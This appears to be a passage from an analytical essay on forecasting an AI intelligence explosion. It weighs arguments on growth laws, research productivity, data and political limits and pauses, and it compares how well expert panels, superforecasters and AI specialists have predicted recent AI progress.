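The dates from these models could all be wrong in the same direction. Some people argue that they are too early because research will slow down as AI improves, or because something the models leave out, such as electricity or politics, will hold it back. Others argue that they are too late because the models underrate what more intelligent researchers could do, and because forecasters keep underestimating AI.

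### Does more intelligence make better designers?

Chalmers defended Good's argument with what he called a proportionality thesis: if a designer becomes more intelligent by some percentage, it also becomes better at designing intelligent machines by the same percentage. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again. Chalmers acknowledged that the gains might shrink instead, for example by half each time. In the next table, every case starts with a gain of 10% over the human level:

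| Gain from each generation | Level after 10 generations | Highest level | Generations to reach 100 times the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gain before | 1.2 times human | 1.2 times | never |
| 10% smaller than the gain before | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | never |
| Always 10% | 2.6 times | no limit | 49 |
| 10% larger than the gain before | 4.4 times | no limit | 20 |

Even gains that shrink slowly run out, and in the second row AI never becomes three times as intelligent as people. Chalmers replied that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, only for as many generations as AI needs to get far beyond human ability. He also thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He argued that the computer pioneer Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would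 design nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, and disputes only how it would grow from there. He objects that Turing worked near the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to come, so his example is little evidence of whether the gains would continue over dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. Both objections seem right. The Turing example is consistent with every row of the table, since the rows differ only in what happens later.

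### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad begins his own case by arguing that advocates of an intelligence explosion are making an unusual claim and need correspondingly strong evidence for it. They usually have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and very few things have ever kept growing at an accelerating rate long enough to increase that much.

Thorstad then argues that research almost always gets harder. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. He doesn't expect AI researchers to escape this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

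This argument is weaker against recent models than against Good, because those models already include a β above zero. Thorstad warns that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. But the number of AI researchers also grows with each round. If r is 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency make the next doubling about 320 times as hard, but the same chips can run 1,024 times as many researchers, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the next doubling is 5,800 times as hard and progress slows down. Thorstad's warning applies in both cases, so it doesn't help determine which is more likely.

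Thorstad's examples could help with that if someone turned them into values of r. If crop yields were growing by about 2% a year at the start (an assumption, since he gives no figure), the agricultural numbers imply an r of about 0.6. The history of chip density implies about 5. These fields differ so much that their average would be a poor guide to AI.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. He challenged his opponents to find a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon arguably has, but whether growth is exponential depends on the choice of scale, as it does with chess ratings. None of these scales measures how much AI research a system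 can do, so the trends aren't evidence about the gap or the growth law until someone links them to research output.

Thorstad's case is strongest against the dates for a mathematical singularity, which depend on growth accelerating without limit. It is much weaker against a forecast such as Davidson and Houlden's, where AI makes three years of progress in one year and then slows down as possible improvements run out. An acceleration that short doesn't require sustained growth over many orders of magnitude.

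### Data, money and politics

Some people accept that AI could speed up research on algorithms but doubt that better algorithms are what AI lacks. Ege Erdil, lead author of the estimates of r for computer vision and chess, expects AI to take longer than most of the forecasters here do. A 2025 essay he wrote with two others is one of the sources Cunningham and colleagues cite for the concern that AI could run short of high-quality data. If AI learns most of its skills from examples and exercises made for each kind of work, millions of AI researchers looking for better algorithms might not help much.

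The paper also cites an argument by Beren Millidge that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering the text used in the main training run probably gives a one-time gain. But companies may be able to keep producing exercises for later training, and AI could help design them. The paper cites another estimate suggesting that most new algorithms let AI learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

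A shortage of data could delay AI that does every job by decades while barely delaying AI that does AI research. AI companies have plenty of material on their own research, including code, test results and records of failed experiments, and computers can check much of it. They have far less on how a good manager or nurse makes decisions.

Money could run short as well. Cunningham and colleagues mention forthcoming work by Basil Halperin on whether AI companies might "run out of GDP". If AI development took 1% of world output and its cost tripled every year, it would need all of world output after 4.2 years. Either AI would have to make the economy grow much faster by then, or spending on chips would have to grow more slowly.

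Local opposition is already stopping some American data-centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* showing that at least 20 were cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. They also point to the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos, after an earlier hands-off policy, as a reason to take political obstacles more seriously.

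A shortage of chips or power would cause a longer delay if feedback from AI is weak, so people who expect weak feedback have the most reason to watch for one. In the example from the previous section, a 10,000-fold gain takes 3.4 years with a growing supply of chips and a p of 1.1, and holding the supply constant adds 2.6 years. With a p of 0.9, which represents weaker feedback, holding it constant adds more than nine years.

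### What a pause would do to the date

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivation. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, or prevent others from building them, and the machines might not want successors. Almost none of the models include these decisions, and the AI Futures forecasters explicitly leave them out.

It might seem that stopping research for a year would simply delay every date by a year. But if companies keep buying chips during the pause, research resumes at a faster pace than when it stopped. The table uses the same 10,000-fold gain, with a p of 1.1 and new chips making research 35% faster each year:

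| When research stops for a year | Chip supply during the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | keeps growing | 5 months |
| After 3 of the 3.4 years | keeps growing | 11 months |
| At any time | stops growing | 12 months |

An early pause loses most of its effect because there is plenty of time to use the extra chips afterwards. A pause close to the end delays the result by almost its full length. This calculation leaves out what people learn or decide during the pause, which may be the main reason to pause.

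If companies or governments paused the research, a model's date could be wrong even if the model had the capability gap and the growth law right. A miss caused by a pause would therefore not show that the equations were wrong, although the forecast would still have been a bad prediction of what would actually happen. Forecasters could avoid this confusion by publishing one date for what is technically possible and another that allows for deliberate delays.

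### Smarter researchers as well as more of them

Most of the models treat better AI software as a way to run more researchers, or faster ones, on the same chips. If AI also becomes more intelligent, their dates could be too late.

More copies of an AI are a good substitute for a better AI on some problems. If an average researcher has one chance in a million of making a discovery in a year and an exceptional one has one chance in a thousand, a company can replace the exceptional researcher with a thousand average ones. But if an average researcher would never think of the idea, no number of average researchers is enough. Models that measure intelligence in copies leave out problems of this kind.

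Davidson and Houlden do allow for more capable AI, and their result depends on it. They doubled their estimate of r because efficient training also produces better models. Without the doubling, and with their other adjustments scaled in the same way, r would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and growth would slow from the start. So leaving out more capable AI can remove the acceleration from a forecast entirely, not just change its date.

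The evidence is mixed on whether AI is becoming a better researcher, not just a cheaper one. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study they cite, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. In another, AI attempting whole research projects showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

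These results show roughly how capable AI is at one time, so they mainly help estimate the capability gap. To learn about the growth law, researchers would have to repeat the tests on successive models and see whether each improvement in AI adds more or less to research than the one before.

### What AI companies may know first

An acceleration would begin inside AI companies, months before outsiders could use or test the resulting models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown research centre CSET on its July 2025 workshop, calls the automation of AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely this was. Some people see AI's growing role as the beginning of full automation, others as the ordinary use of better software tools.

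A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began on 20 April 2026 is a small example of this delay. At that time, the longest time horizon METR had published at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had already reported on that model in April, so most of the panel probably answered from a baseline about half as long as the horizon an AI company had already reached.

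Companies also have figures that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research. If AI really had taken over 26% of the tasks, Davidson's 2023 model, with his best guess for the strength of bottlenecks, implies that research output would be multiplied by between 1.35 and 2.5, so research might not have doubled in speed.

Access to such information doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about when AI closes the gap, but AI that could build its successor unaided might still take as long to do it as people do.

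### General forecasters have been too slow

Past forecasts are another way to judge whether people expect too much or too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. They included subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results for the 38 questions that now have answers.

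Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Yet the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to have been removed from the air.

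The institute's later panel made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

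That example is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the score was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three. With so few problems, a score of five is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Still, AI took only weeks to reach a level that the median expert had expected it to reach in five years.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons are more useful here, because the AI Futures Model depends on them. In the spring 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 1.5 hours, this implies a doubling time of seven months, the same as the average from 2019 to 2025. While the survey was still open, the Mythos result came within 20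 minutes of the 3.4 hours forecast for the end of the year.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from the Mythos result in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or around February 2027 if it doubled every seven. It would take until 2030 only if it doubled about once every three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which still implies a sharp slowdown.

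### AI specialists have sometimes been too fast

People who follow AI most closely have made errors in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace from its publication in April 2025, AI would take over coding in March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence would come in May 2029 instead of December 2027.

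Progress at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace is slightly ahead of Kokotajlo's forecast and far ahead of Lifland's, because the scenario was faster than either of them expected by the time they published it. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If AI had been on course to reach that milestone in mid-2028, and every step had slowed down equally, progress would have been about 60% as fast as in the scenario. For mid-2030, it would have been about 37% as fast.

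Part of the shortfall also arises because the group lowered its estimate of AI's past uplift. When it wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its study in which AI slowed programmers down. The group later decided that AI's uplift in late 2025 was about what it had thought the uplift was in early 2025. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project says that this arguably makes the grade too harsh. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group says that the low score for uplift came mostly from the lower starting level, not from slower growth. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario.

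The blog *Planned Obsolescence* reports the same combination of errors. In December 2024 its author recorded predictions for the end of 2025 in a public survey. About half of the survey was about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest was about real-world effects, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The author's predictions turned out somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue, which is a reason to doubt the common view that AI does well on tests but has little practical use. But revenue is weak evidence about the growth law, because it can rise when more customers adopt the same AI.

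*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AI of general human ability by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, has little to do with the date.

General panels have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and at least some specialists have predicted faster. The truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between them. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future did not hold consistently different views about long-term risks. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. A measured trend is therefore probably a better guide than a panel for the next year or two, but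 we can't tell from its success so far when the trend will change.

Nearly all this evidence is about how quickly AI is closing the gap. If AI progresses at 65% of the pace a model predicted, the model's k is too high, and every wait should be about 54% longer. An error in p would be much harder to detect, because good scores for 2025 would have fit a p of either 0.9 or 1.1.

Time passing without a superhuman coder is also evidence. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic published forecasts for when one would arrive, and in Lifland's time-horizon model the middle 80% ran from 2025 to 2039. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance of arrival by October 2026. Since it hasn't arrived, the forecaster should rule out those cases, and the new median is the date by which they had originally given a 65% chance of arrival. Forecasts that put a lot of probability on early dates therefore move later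 even if AI improves exactly as expected.

### Two kinds of doubt about an explosion

The spring 2026 panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

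Because of the "if", the experts' two answers combine to give only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. AI that can do all AI research could come long before AI that outdoes nearly everyone in every office job, so 2050 is not the panel's date for an intelligence explosion. But the 2050 date is hard to reconcile with an explosion in the early 2030s that soon spreads to other work. The experts must expect either a wide gap or slow growth after AI closes it, and the date alone doesn't show which.

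METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

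This is a demanding target. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, or several million-fold in six years. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. If it doesn't, fitting those six years of growth into two would require algorithms to become more than 400 times as efficient each year instead of three times, which is nearly six times as many doublings. The last possible two-year period begins in January 2027, so if growth that year were normal, five years' worth would have to happen in 2028.

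Cunningham and colleagues list these forecasts among the best evidence for an acceleration, which is odd because the typical answer in the survey was that it probably wouldn't happen. But the low figures don't rule out a slower or later acceleration.

The participants also said how their answers would change if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The median superforecaster's probability of a threefold acceleration by 2029 rose from 8% to 18%, so the size of the capability gap was a large part of that group's doubt. The median expert's probability hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups still thought the acceleration unlikely, so their remaining doubt must be mostly about how much AI research labour would speed up progress, or how soon.

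A stronger condition changed the forecasts more. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR warns that the sample was small, that some participants may have understood the questions differently, and that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. But a larger survey with the same design could ask each forecaster to estimate when AI will be able to replace researchers, how much faster research will then go, and how likely it is to keep accelerating.
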